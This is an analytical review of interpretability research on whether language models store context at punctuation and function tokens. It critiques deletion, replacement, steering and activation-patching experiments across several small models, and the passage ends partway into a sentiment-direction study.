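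Zhang and colleagues conclude that predicting content tokens after function tokens dominates training. The averages alone don't establish this, because a group's share of the total loss also depends on how common it is. Function tokens make up 40% of the text. If they occurred at random, 24% of all transitions would be from a function token to a content token, and 36% would be from one content token to another. In the 8B model, content tokens that follow content tokens would then contribute slightly more to the average loss than those that follow function tokens (1.11 against 1.02). Word order isn't random, so the real shares will differ. The figure for content tokens that follow content tokens also includes the later pieces of split words, which are often easy to predict.

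*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) independently supports the premise that content words require more context. It tracks the layer at which a model's eventual prediction first becomes its top candidate. Function words and punctuation marks became the top candidate at much earlier layers than nouns, verbs and adjectives. At layer 10, the top candidate was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction if that prediction was a function word or punctuation mark. The model does the extra processing for a noun at the token before it, which is often an article or preposition.

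However, a difficult next word cannot fully explain the ranking. Adjectives often come right before nouns, yet they were among the worst tokens for reconstructing the prefix. The explanation also fits articles better than full stops, since many sentences begin with an easy word such as "The" or "It". Zhang and colleagues would answer that starting a new phrase or sentence requires the model to use all the preceding text. That may be true of some sentence openings, but their four groups don't separate full stops from articles.

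### How many features a full stop activates

Zhang and colleagues also counted the features that each token activates. They ran 10,000 documents (about 5 million tokens) through Gemma 2 9B and used sparse autoencoders with about a million entries to split the hidden states at three layers into features. They linked a vocabulary token to a feature if the feature was active on that token at least once. At layer 20, the full stop was linked to 51% of all active features, and the ten most frequent tokens together were linked to 76%.

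This method favours frequent tokens. If a feature is active on one token in 100,000, whatever the token is, a token that occurs 200,000 times has an 86% chance of being linked to it, while a token that occurs 100 times has a 0.1% chance. Zhang and colleagues count a single activation the same as thousands and don't equalise how often the tokens occur, so their comparison can't distinguish function tokens from tokens that are merely common.

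Frequency doesn't explain why the coverage changes with depth, because the documents were the same at every layer. The full stop's share rose from 23% at layer 9 to 51% at layer 20, then fell to 37% at layer 31. Full stops thus appear to take on more varied content in the middle layers, although differences between the autoencoders, such as how many features each one activates per token, could account for part of the change.

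In separate examples, Zhang and colleagues looked at features whose meaning they had identified. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to name the capital of Russia in Chinese. A feature for speaking Chinese first activated at the word "Chinese", and one for Russia at "Russia". Both activated again at function tokens, including the colon, "the" and a line break. When the question was about the UK instead, a feature for the UK activated at the same kinds of function tokens.

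They then changed the features at the last line break of a prompt. Asked where Mount Fuji is, the model normally answered "Japan". When they switched on the Chinese feature, it gave the same answer in Chinese. When they also switched on the UK feature, it answered "UK" in Chinese. When they asked for a university and switched on the Russia feature, the model named Moscow State University, so the feature did more than insert the word "Russia".

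These examples show that the features at the last line break influence the answer. But the model predicts the first token of its answer at that position, so a large enough change to the hidden state there would probably alter the output whatever the token was. Showing that function tokens have a special role would require similar interventions on a content token in the same position, or on an earlier comma. There are also few examples, and the researchers chose the features themselves.

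Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, compared function tokens with content tokens. They replaced function tokens before a target word with line breaks and measured how far the word's probability fell, then did the same with an equal number of content tokens. Replacing punctuation lowered the probability more than replacing content tokens at none of the 20 distances tested in GPT-2, 1 of 21 in Llama-3.2-1B and none of 21 in OPT-1.3B. Replacing prepositions had the larger effect at 16 of 21 distances in OPT-1.3B, but at none in the Llama model. These results count against a general rule that function tokens matter more than content tokens, at least in small models. However, line breaks are among the most common function tokens in Zhang and colleagues' list, which weakens the punctuation test because a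 line break may partly substitute for the comma it replaces. Effects also differed by up to a factor of two between repeated runs.

### Little meaning of their own

A comma's hidden state may hold more context because a comma has little meaning of its own to represent. The hidden state of "Tokyo" has to represent a city, a capital and a place in Japan, plus anything else the feed-forward blocks retrieve about it. The decoder in the reconstruction experiment receives all of this in one pooled vector, which may make the earlier text harder to recover. This would explain why adjectives do as badly as nouns, which the difficulty of predicting the next word does not.

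*The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from ModernBERT and BigBird-RoBERTa, two encoder models, in which tokens can draw on text to both sides. For each document, the researchers averaged the hidden states of all content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and, separately, those of all function words (determiners, pronouns and prepositions). They then trained a simple classifier on each kind of average at every layer. Accuracy rose with depth much more steeply for function words than for content words, until the two were nearly equal.

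The function words absorbed meaning from their surroundings and caught up with the content words in classification, but did not clearly overtake them. In the reconstruction experiment, they did better than the content words. Classification requires only the general character of a document, while reconstruction requires its exact words. Averaging over many function words can also combine small amounts of information, so the result holds more than a single article such as "the". The researchers chose encoders because a function word in a decoder-only model such as Llama can't draw on the phrase it introduces, which usually comes after it. This limitation matters less for reconstruction, which involves only the preceding text.

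Researchers could test this explanation with the existing method. If a word's own meaning interferes with the context stored in its token, vague nouns such as "thing" should have a lower reconstruction loss than specific ones such as "scalpel". Researchers would have to match the nouns for frequency, since "thing" is far more common than "scalpel".

### Summaries for later tokens

Razzhigaev and colleagues call function tokens aggregators, suggesting that the model gathers context at these tokens for later tokens to use. This would be what Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. Using an artificial task, Wu and colleagues showed that transformers can learn pre-caching even when it is rarely useful.

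In the task, the model receives a sequence of random numbers $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

where $z_n$, which the model also receives, is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. When $z_n$ is 0, the model only has to repeat the current number. When it is 1, the model needs the sines of the ten numbers before. A useful strategy is to compute $\sin(10\,x_n)$ as soon as $x_n$ arrives, even though it is of no use at that position. At $p = 0.01$, there is a 90% chance that nothing later will need a given sine at all.

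A two-layer transformer nevertheless learned this strategy. Linear probes recovered each sine at its own position after the first layer, and the sines of the earlier numbers after the second. A linear probe can't compute a sine, so the transformer must have computed them. At $p = 0.01$, the normalised error was 0.096 after normal training and 1.10 after myopic training, which removes the incentive to prepare for later positions. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26.

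There is less reason to expect such sacrifices in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained another GPT-2-sized model to make the best possible prediction at each position while taking the hidden states of earlier positions from a normally trained model. Its training did not reward preparing information for later positions, yet its average surprisal was only slightly lower, at 3.26 against the normal model's 3.28. The normal model therefore gives up very little accuracy in its current prediction to help later ones. Storing context at a full stop may still be worthwhile if it barely worsens the next prediction, as might be the case where predicting the next token takes little computation.

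Wu and colleagues don't break down their results by type of token. One could test the summary explanation by running the reconstruction experiment on two models of the same size, one with normal and one with myopic training. If commas and articles kept their advantage over nouns in the myopic model, one could explain it without assuming that the model stores information for later tokens. If the advantage disappeared, that would support the summary explanation, but an intervention would still be needed to show that the model uses the summaries when it processes later tokens.

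### How much text one vector can carry

Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, tested whether a single vector can hold a long stretch of text. They added one new token to a model's vocabulary and placed it in front of a text. They then froze the model and adjusted only the new token's embedding, for up to 3,000 steps, until the model reproduced the text from it word for word. Each text required its own memory token.

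They tried this on pieces of a recent blog post that was unlikely to be in the models' training data, and on Spanish text from a university website. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced every text, including 20 blog pieces of about 213 tokens each and 20 Spanish passages averaging 237 tokens. Smaller models did worse. The results below are for the longer blog pieces.

| Model | Numbers in the embedding | Tokens predicted correctly | Texts reproduced exactly |
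|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 13% | 0 of 20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 60% | 1 of 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 85% | 7 of 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 100% | 20 of 20 |

GPT-2 reproduced 11 of 20 pieces of about 23 tokens. Larger models have longer embeddings and are also better at predicting text, so comparing models by size doesn't show which of the two matters more.

A rough calculation helps explain the perfect score. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so specifying one token takes at most 17 bits and specifying 213 takes about 3,600. An embedding of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has about 65,500 bits. The embedding needs even less information than the calculation suggests, because it only has to correct the model where its predictions would be wrong. A noun's hidden state in such a model should therefore have enough room for the noun's meaning and a good deal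 of context. If nouns carry less context, the cause is probably how the model or the decoder works, not a lack of room in the vector.

Sastre and Rosá train each memory token to reproduce one exact text, which took about 700 steps on average for the longer texts in Llama-3.1-8B. By contrast, the model computes an ordinary comma's hidden states in a single pass, without adjusting them to make the preceding text recoverable. Sastre and Rosá also compare their results with 500xCompressor (Li, Su and Collier, 2024), which trains an encoder to compress texts in one pass. When it compressed texts of similar length into one token with Llama-3-8B, its reconstructions had a word-overlap score of only about 0.6, where 1 would be complete overlap. Even a system trained for compression therefore recovers much less of the text than optimising a vector for each text can.

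Trained tokens can do more than reproduce text. In *TokMem*, Wu et al. trained single tokens to store procedures for a frozen model. On 1,000 tasks, these tokens outperformed a method that retrieves relevant text and adds it to the prompt. But Wu et al. had trained them to steer the model's responses. Sastre and Rosá did not train their memory tokens to do this, and without further training they could not get the model to use the stored text for any task except reproducing it.

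## Deleting, replacing and inserting punctuation in the text

If a model relies on the context it stores at commas and articles, its answers should get worse when those tokens are removed from the prompt. Razzhigaev and colleagues removed them and found lower accuracy in almost every case. However, removing tokens changes the prompt in several ways at once, so lower accuracy can have causes other than lost storage.

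### The deletion test

Razzhigaev and colleagues tested four small models on two benchmarks. MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. BABILong-4k has questions about a few simple facts scattered through long passages from books, with up to about 4,000 tokens in total. They deleted stopwords (common function words such as "the" and "and"), punctuation, both, or only articles. Under a fifth rule, GPT-4o deleted stopwords and punctuation marks only where this left the meaning unchanged. The table gives the proportion of correct answers.

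| Text | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU** | | | | |
| Original | 0.398 | 0.423 | 0.430 | 0.362 |
| No articles | 0.386 | 0.413 | 0.415 | 0.356 |
| No punctuation | 0.391 | 0.411 | 0.419 | 0.348 |
| No stopwords | 0.347 | 0.359 | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| No stopwords or punctuation | 0.342 | 0.350 | 0.351 | 0.322 |
| GPT-4o's choice | 0.377 | 0.392 | 0.403 | 0.346 |
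| **BABILong-4k** | | | | |
| Original | 0.420 | 0.373 | 0.388 | 0.366 |
| No articles | 0.386 | 0.368 | 0.389 | 0.348 |
| No punctuation | 0.377 | 0.322 | 0.359 | 0.333 |
| No stopwords | 0.334 | 0.324 | 0.331 | 0.326 |
| No stopwords or punctuation | 0.322 | 0.314 | 0.307 | 0.322 |
| GPT-4o's choice | 0.387 | 0.312 | 0.360 | 0.308 |

Accuracy fell in 39 of the 40 comparisons. The exception was Llama-3-8B on BABILong, which scored 0.389 without articles and 0.388 with them, so the claim that deletion "consistently degrades" performance is slightly too strong.

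The drops vary a lot in size. On MMLU, deleting punctuation lowered Llama-3-8B's score only from 0.430 to 0.419, while deleting stopwords lowered it to 0.365. Averaged over the four models, the MMLU drop was 1.1 percentage points for punctuation and 5.3 for stopwords. On BABILong, it was 3.9 points for punctuation and 5.8 for stopwords. Punctuation may matter more on BABILong because full stops separate the relevant facts from the surrounding novel.

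On BABILong, Mistral-7B scored slightly lower after GPT-4o's deletions than after deleting every stopword and punctuation mark (0.312 against 0.314), and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored clearly lower (0.308 against 0.322). GPT-4o's deletions should have done less harm. The differences may be noise, or GPT-4o may have changed the text in other ways while copying out thousands of tokens. Razzhigaev and colleagues report neither error bars nor a check of GPT-4o's edits.

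The test also had no control that deleted an equal number of content words, so it can't show that function tokens matter more than other tokens.

### What deletion changes besides storage

Deleting a word can change the meaning of a question. Many stopword lists include "not", and removing it from "Which of these is not a mammal?" reverses the question. Even if the meaning stays the same, the model has to process text unlike most of its training data. It also loses a position where it might have stored context. Razzhigaev and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the lost position, but their figures combine all three effects.

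The number of deleted tokens matters too. Deleting all stopwords changes far more of the text than deleting only articles. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) tested how well language models identify the author of a text with different kinds of stopwords masked. Differences in accuracy depended largely on the number of masked words, not on their kind.

Deletion also moves the remaining words closer together. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) compared deleting function words with leaving them in place but blocking all attention to and from them. Both methods prevent other tokens from using anything stored at the function words, but deletion reduced accuracy on a grammar test more, which the researchers attribute to lost information about position. Some of the harm from deletion is therefore unrelated to storage, at least in these models, which the researchers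 trained on altered versions of a language.

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, separated lost information from unfamiliar text by training models on edited text. Their models had the GPT-2 architecture and predicted Wikipedia text that followed 512 earlier tokens. The researchers deleted words only from those earlier tokens and measured the share of useful information lost:

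$$A = \frac{L_{\text{edited}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $L$ is the average surprisal when the earlier text is edited, complete or absent. The measure is 0 if the deletion did not raise surprisal, and 1 if surprisal was as high with the edited text as with no earlier text.

When the model predicted the first 256 tokens after the edited text, keeping only nouns and verbs in that text lost 13% of the useful information. Keeping only function words lost considerably more. For the next 256 tokens, keeping only content words gave better predictions than keeping everything. O'Connor and Andreas suspect this is because it reduced overfitting. Distant function words thus add little that a model can't get from the content words, provided it has trained on text edited in this way.

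Deletions that had hurt performance only slightly in the retrained models hurt it a lot in a model trained on ordinary text, where words were deleted only at test time. Lost meaning can't explain the difference, because the same words were missing in both cases. Either the shortened text was unfamiliar to the model, or the model had learned to store context at function tokens, while the retrained models had learned to store it elsewhere. Retraining can't distinguish these explanations.

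The harm also depends on the task. In *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) shortened prompts for GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Deleting half of the words at random reduced average accuracy on school mathematics problems from 34% to 3%. The same deletion changed scores on four kinds of long-context task by about two points at most, and three of the four scores rose. The original scores on these tasks were low (between 10% and 33%), so they had less room to fall.

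In a separate test, they deleted single words throughout the prompt. Deleting "the" had almost no effect on question answering, but deleting "a" lowered scores. They speculate that tokens for uninformative words may serve as registers, where a model keeps intermediate results. If so, it is unclear why "a" would be a register and "the" would not.

### Replacing tokens instead of deleting them

Dangal and Shakya's replacement test is more controlled than deletion. They replaced function tokens with line breaks, which kept the text the same length, and compared the results with those from replacing an equal number of content tokens. They were testing an extension of the function token hypothesis that they call a relay chain, in which each function token carries context over a limited distance before the next one takes over.

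In Wikipedia texts, they made the replacements in windows of different lengths before each target word. The table shows the number of window lengths at which replacing function tokens lowered the target's probability more than replacing content tokens did.

| Tokens replaced | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 7 of 20 | 8 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Prepositions | 7 of 20 | 0 of 21 | 16 of 21 |
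| Punctuation | 0 of 20 | 1 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Replacing punctuation lowered the target's probability by only 0.009 on average in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, and by 0.026 in OPT-1.3B. The drop should have been larger if commas and full stops were the main carriers of context, unless the line breaks took over that role.

The strongest evidence for a relay chain comes from prepositions in OPT-1.3B. With a window of five tokens, replacing prepositions lowered the target's probability by 0.064, compared with 0.126 for content tokens. With a window of 50 tokens, the drop was 0.094 for prepositions and 0.063 for content tokens. Dangal and Shakya conclude that prepositions matter more as the target gets further away. However, two thirds of the 50-token drop for prepositions already appeared with the five-token window, so much of it may come from prepositions close to the target, where they constrain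 grammar directly.

The windows also overlap, since a 50-token window contains everything in a 45-token one, so the 16 positive results are not independent. Dangal and Shakya list 25 tokens among the lengths with a statistically significant advantage for prepositions, but their table shows slightly more damage from content tokens at that length (0.081 against 0.078). Repeated runs also differ by more than enough to reverse many of these comparisons.

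Llama-3.2-1B showed the opposite trend. The damage from replacing prepositions shrank as the window grew, and the target's rank among the model's predictions even improved. Dangal and Shakya suggest that rotary position encoding makes function tokens redundant as markers of position. None of this model's results remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so the trend may be noise.

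They also estimated that 83–89% of positions in ordinary English lie within reach of an article, with similar shares for prepositions and for punctuation marks. They took the reach of each kind of token from the replacement experiment, where articles and punctuation had little special effect, so the estimate mainly shows that these tokens are common.

### Inserting commas

In the next experiment, Dangal and Shakya added commas. They describe the best-performing positions as clause boundaries, but their rule put a comma between any two adjacent content words, so "old stone bridge" would become "old, stone, bridge". For comparison, they inserted the same number of random content words at random positions.

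In GPT-2, with the target 80 tokens away, the commas lowered its probability by 0.007 and the random words by 0.029. This only shows that commas disrupted the text less than random words did, though Dangal and Shakya count it as a benefit of the commas. They also describe the results inconsistently, treating a lower probability as damage for GPT-2 but a slightly higher one as harm for Llama-3.2-1B.

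The results for Llama-3.2-3B give better evidence of a real benefit. At a distance of 50 tokens, the commas improved the target's rank by 3,294 places on average, compared with 280 for the random words. But the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and the changes in probability were around one in 100,000, so the targets were mostly words to which the model gave a very low probability with or without the commas. The significance tests compared the commas' effect with zero instead of with the effect of the random words.

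Commas between content words also did better than commas at every tenth or twentieth token. Dangal and Shakya conclude that alignment with syntax matters more than the number of commas. They acknowledge that their random placement leaves open whether the comma itself matters. Inserting other tokens at the same positions would test this.

### Directing more attention to function tokens

Finally, Dangal and Shakya left the text unchanged and altered the attention weights. They added a bias $b_j$ to the score of every function token before the softmax:

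$$\alpha'_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} + b_j)}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d} + b_i)}$$

For all other tokens, the bias was zero. With the largest bias Dangal and Shakya tried, 2, attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama-3.2-1B. These increases are surprisingly small. A bias of 2 multiplies a token's term in the softmax numerator by about 7.4, so in a head that gives 30% of its attention to function tokens, the weight on each of them should become about 2.5 times as large. The intervention may have been weaker than intended, or the average may have included other tokens. They did not check the change at longer distances.

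The bias did not reliably help. It made no significant difference in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B and seemed to harm Llama-3.2-3B, although that result comes from only two runs. In OPT-1.3B, small improvements at short distances and small losses at longer ones roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya report these effects as percentage points of "degradation", which they define only for attention weights, so it is unclear how directly they measure prediction quality.

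They conclude that function tokens contribute through what their hidden states compute, not through the attention they receive. But later tokens can use those hidden states only through attention. Training has already adjusted how much attention each token receives, so adding more attention to function tokens may not help, even if the model stores important context in them. Reducing attention to function tokens would be a more direct test.

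A retrieval test supports Dangal and Shakya's view less than they suggest. They gave the models four facts about people with invented names and counted how often the correct name ranked above the other three, which guessing would achieve about 25% of the time. With the relevant fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5%. OPT-1.3B also had the smaller decline in attention between 5 and 80 tokens (82%, against 90% in Llama-3.2-1B). This contradicts their claim that the difference in retrieval is the opposite of what the decline in attention would predict. Both models did better at longer distances even though attention was lower, which counts against a simple link between attention and retrieval. However, changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts, and the study covers only base models with at most 3.2 billion parameters.

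### Changing the character between examples

Changing a single punctuation mark can have large effects even when it doesn't remove any token that might store information. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, gave models several solved examples before each question and changed only the character between the examples. They tried 30 characters, including commas, full stops and line breaks. These are the best and worst accuracies on MMLU.

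| Model | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (!) | 40.1% ($) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) |

The gaps are larger than the biggest drop in Razzhigaev and colleagues' deletion test, which was 9.8 points. That test used MMLU without solved examples, so the set-ups differ, but Su and colleagues' results show that formatting alone can change accuracy enough to explain such drops. GPT-4o's gap may be partly due to the scoring program missing some answers, because the researchers had to extract its choices from generated text. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the gaps for the four open models were only 2 to 10 points.

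Su and colleagues then added a sentence naming the separating character to the prompt. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a test of everyday knowledge from 29.9% to 57.8%. The models' weights did not change, so the gains came from the prompt. They suggest that the models often had trouble recognising where one example ended and the next began.

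The researchers also tried to reduce the sensitivity by training. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.2-3B on data with randomly varied separators and another copy normally. MMLU accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 56.5% after the varied training and from 57.0% to 58.1% after the normal training. They conclude that varied training did not help, but the normally trained copy had almost no sensitivity left to remove. They don't report the model's sensitivity before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether normal fine-tuning had already removed it.

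### Marking the ends of sentences

Liu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Think in Sentences*, kept the existing punctuation and added a special marker after every sentence. In the prompting version, the solved examples and the question contained the markers, and the model continued the pattern in its answer. Accuracy rose in 14 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was on DROP, a test of reading comprehension, where Qwen2-7B improved from 38.1% to 50.6%. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 improved from 75.1% to 79.1%.

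The same number of markers helped only a little when placed at random. Markers after every 4 or 8 tokens made results worse, while markers after every 32 or 64 tokens, close to the usual length of a sentence, worked better. In a comparison of different markers, distinctive symbols helped on all three benchmarks, but an extra full stop or line break gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary punctuation is too ambiguous to mark a boundary clearly, since a full stop can also occur in an abbreviation or a number.

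In the training version, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on text with markers. They compared it with one copy trained on the same text without markers and another trained to use ten extra "pause" tokens, which do not mark sentence ends. They also tested the marker-trained model on prompts without markers, which helps separate the effect of training from that of the prompt.

| Training data | Prompt | GSM8K | DROP |
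|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Ordinary | 72.5% | 48.5% |
| Text with markers | Ordinary | 71.4% | 50.9% |
| Text with markers | With markers | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| Text with pause tokens | With pause tokens | 75.4% | 56.0% |

On GSM8K, the marker-trained model beat the ordinary one only when the prompt contained markers. On DROP, it kept 2.4 points of its 5.8-point advantage without them. The 3.4 points it lost may overstate the value of the markers, because a prompt without markers differs from the text the model was trained on. Razzhigaev and colleagues' deletion test may overstate the value of ordinary punctuation for the same reason.

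The gains might come from better reasoning instead of better storage of the text. On MMLU, marker training raised accuracy by 1.1 points when the model wrote out its reasoning, but lowered it by 0.7 points when it had to answer immediately. On DROP, however, the models improved without writing out any reasoning, so the markers could have helped them store the content of each sentence in the passage. But pause tokens helped slightly more than the markers did on DROP, so the improvement doesn't depend on having an extra token at the end of each sentence.

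## Overwriting the hidden states of punctuation inside the model

Researchers can overwrite a comma's hidden state to test whether later layers use it. Unlike deleting the comma, this doesn't change the text, the distances between words or the number of positions where the model can store information. They run the model on the original prompt up to a chosen layer, replace the comma's vector, and then run the remaining layers. If the answer changes, the later layers must have been using that vector, either at its own position or through attention from other tokens.

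The choice of layer affects how the result should be interpreted. If researchers overwrite a full stop's hidden state after the eighth layer, later tokens have already had seven layers to copy from it. An unchanged answer then shows only that the model no longer needed that state, and the model may have used it in earlier layers.

### Three interventions

Let $S$ be a set of tokens, such as all the full stops in a prompt. The three interventions at layer $\ell$ are

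$$\text{necessity:}\quad h_t^{\ell} \leftarrow 0 \ \text{ for } t \in S$$

$$\text{sufficiency:}\quad h_t^{\ell} \leftarrow 0 \ \text{ for } t \notin S$$

$$\text{interchange:}\quad h_t^{\ell}(\text{base}) \leftarrow h_t^{\ell}(\text{override}) \ \text{ for } t \in S$$

The tokens in $S$ are necessary if the first intervention ruins the model's answers, and sufficient if the second leaves them intact. When the same fact is stored at both "nice" and the full stop, neither token may be necessary, even if each is sufficient for that fact. Many researchers call an interchange "activation patching".

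In an example from Chauhan and colleagues, the base prompt begins "Dave is nice. Fiona is grey." and the override prompt begins "Ben is purple. Adam is cool." The base prompt doesn't mention Ben, so the right answer to "Is Ben purple?" is "Unknown". For the interchange, researchers run the override prompt, record the hidden state of its first full stop at one layer, and insert it at the first full stop of the base run. "Dave", "is" and "nice" keep their hidden states at that layer. If the answer changes to "True", the fact about Ben must have come through the full stop, since nothing else before the question contains it.

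Interchange accuracy is the share of prompts for which the model gives the answer that would be correct if the override sentence had fully replaced the original. Some questions test whether the new fact is present, and others test whether the old one has been removed.

### Full stops and question marks in three small models

Chauhan and colleagues applied these interventions to GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) and a Gemma model (2 billion). The models had to answer "True", "False" or "Unknown" to short logic puzzles from the RuleTaker dataset, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Chauhan and Geiger (2024) had already found, in *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*, that GPT-2, once trained on this dataset, gathers information about sentences and rules at full stops.

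All three models needed fine-tuning to do the task. *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026), the March 2026 version of the study, has the same main results as the August 2025 version but adds the accuracy before fine-tuning. That accuracy was 27% for GPT-2, 44% for DeepSeek-Coder and 45% for Gemma, and solved examples in the prompt barely helped. After fine-tuning, accuracy was 96%, 93% and 96%.

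The researchers first treated full stops and question marks as one set. They number layers from zero.

| Model | Layers where punctuation is sufficient | Layers where it is both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7 to 11 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | first and last | 1 of 24 (the first) |
| Gemma | 12, 15 and 17 | none |

In GPT-2, they also tested the two marks separately. The question mark alone was necessary and sufficient in layer 4 and in the last five layers, 7 to 11, which are the GPT-2 layers in the table. Full stops alone were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4.

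### Where the model gives its answer

The model may produce its answer at the question mark, which ends the question. Chauhan and colleagues don't state which token's output they used, but the GPT-2 results suggest it was the question mark's. Layer 11 is the last layer, so its output at one token can't affect any other token. If accuracy stays high when only the question mark's output from that layer is left intact, the answer must come from the question mark. It could come from a token right after the question mark only if the researchers had overwritten the input to layer 11, and they describe overwriting the output.

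If so, the architecture guarantees the result at the last layer, because the question mark's state alone determines the output there, so the answer survives only if that state is kept. If the prompt ended with "round" and no question mark, the same would be true of "round". Zeroing the question mark in the layers just before the last erases everything the answer position has gathered so far and leaves few layers in which to gather it again. The late-layer results thus suggest that the information GPT-2 needs for the answer has reached that position by about layer 7, but they don't show that GPT-2 uses punctuation to summarise text. Repeating the test with a word such as "Answer" after the question would separate the effect of punctuation from the effect of being the last token.

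By the same reasoning, a set of tokens at the last layer should pass both tests if it includes the answer position and fail both if it doesn't. In DeepSeek-Coder, however, punctuation at that layer was sufficient but not necessary. Chauhan and colleagues describe accuracy as high or low without giving a cut-off, which may explain the mismatch. Setting the answer position to zero makes the model give the same answer to every question, and that answer may be right often enough not to count as a failure.

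Another GPT-2 result is harder to explain. Accuracy was high when the researchers kept only the hidden states of the full stops after layer 7 and zeroed the rest, including those of the question. They suggest that information passes from the full stops to the question mark at this layer. But the full stops come before the question, so the causal mask prevents their hidden states from containing any information about it. Either the answers were easy to guess from the facts alone, or some prompts had a full stop after the question.

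### What zeros do to the later layers

The architecture doesn't explain why the model depends on full stops in layers 0 to 4, so this dependence could be evidence that full stops store facts. However, zeroing creates hidden states that never occur in normal use, and these can impair the model whether or not full stops store facts.

A zeroed token still takes part in attention. In models such as DeepSeek-Coder and Gemma, a hidden state of zeros produces a key and a value of zeros. The attention score is then 0, and because $e^0 = 1$, the token still receives some weight. Suppose a head gives "round" a score of 3 and all other tokens much lower scores, so that nearly all its attention goes to "round". If 20 of the other tokens become zeros, the weight on "round" falls to

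$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + 20} \approx 0.5$$

and the head's output shrinks by half. In GPT-2, layer normalisation adds a learned constant, so every zeroed token has the same non-zero key and value. Heads then mix a meaningless constant into their output.

One experiment suggests that such damage matters. GPT-2 still answered well when Chauhan and colleagues kept only the question mark after layer 4. When they restored some of the other tokens but left the full stops at zero, accuracy fell, and restoring more tokens lowered it further. They propose that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. But the presence of these tokens alone isn't harmful, because the unmodified model has all of them and answers 96% of questions correctly.

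The same experiment weakens the case that full stops are necessary at layer 4. If the question mark's state is enough by itself, the model needs nothing more from the full stops. Zeroing them must hurt for some other reason, probably because the later layers can't properly process intact words next to zeroed full stops. This argument doesn't apply to layers 0 to 3, where the question mark alone wasn't enough.

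The 2026 version explains that the researchers tested sufficiency as well as necessity because other parts of the network may compensate for a zeroed token.

### Swapping one full stop for another

An interchange replaces a full stop's hidden state with one from another real full stop, rather than with zeros. In DeepSeek-Coder, interchange accuracy for the first full stop was just above 20% in the earliest layers, jumped to about 60% at layer 4 and then returned to about 20%. In GPT-2, accuracy also peaked at layer 4. In Gemma, the swap had almost no effect.

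Chauhan and colleagues also swapped all the words of the first sentence while leaving its full stop unchanged. Accuracy started high in all three models and then dropped sharply. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek-Coder, the drop coincided with the peak for the full stop. The researchers suggest that the first few layers move information from the words to the full stop. The later decline at the full stop would fit this account if other tokens had by then copied the relevant information.

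This is better evidence of storage than the results for the question mark, because the first full stop comes long before the answer and nothing in the architecture forces the model to use it. The size of the effect is less clear. The 20% in the other layers may come from questions where the model would have given the expected answer without any swap. If so, the real effect at layer 4 is closer to 40 points than 60. The researchers don't report a control that inserts a full stop from an unrelated sentence.

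It is also uncertain whether the full stop is special. The model can store the same fact at any token after "Ben is purple", including the first word of the next sentence. Swapping that word's state would test whether the full stop matters. The 2026 version adds tests that replace the full stop after the first sentence with a line break or an "END" marker, but it doesn't discuss their results.

Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the models may differ because GPT-2 has the shortest context window and so compresses text earlier, or because Google trained Gemma to imitate a larger model. The second explanation fits Gemma 2 2B, the model they name. But that model has 26 layers, and their plots stop at layer 17. The original Gemma 2B has 18 layers, and Google did not train it by imitation. Fine-tuning could also matter, because the researchers adjusted all of GPT-2's weights but used LoRA, which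 trains only a small number of added weights, for the other two models.

### Sentiment at commas and full stops

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found summaries at punctuation marks in models not fine-tuned for the task. They identified a direction in the residual stream that largely captures whether text is positive or negative. They then tested where Pythia-2.8B stores this information in short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Both receive an invitation, and the prompt ends with a phrase such as "John feels very". They measured the gap between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous".

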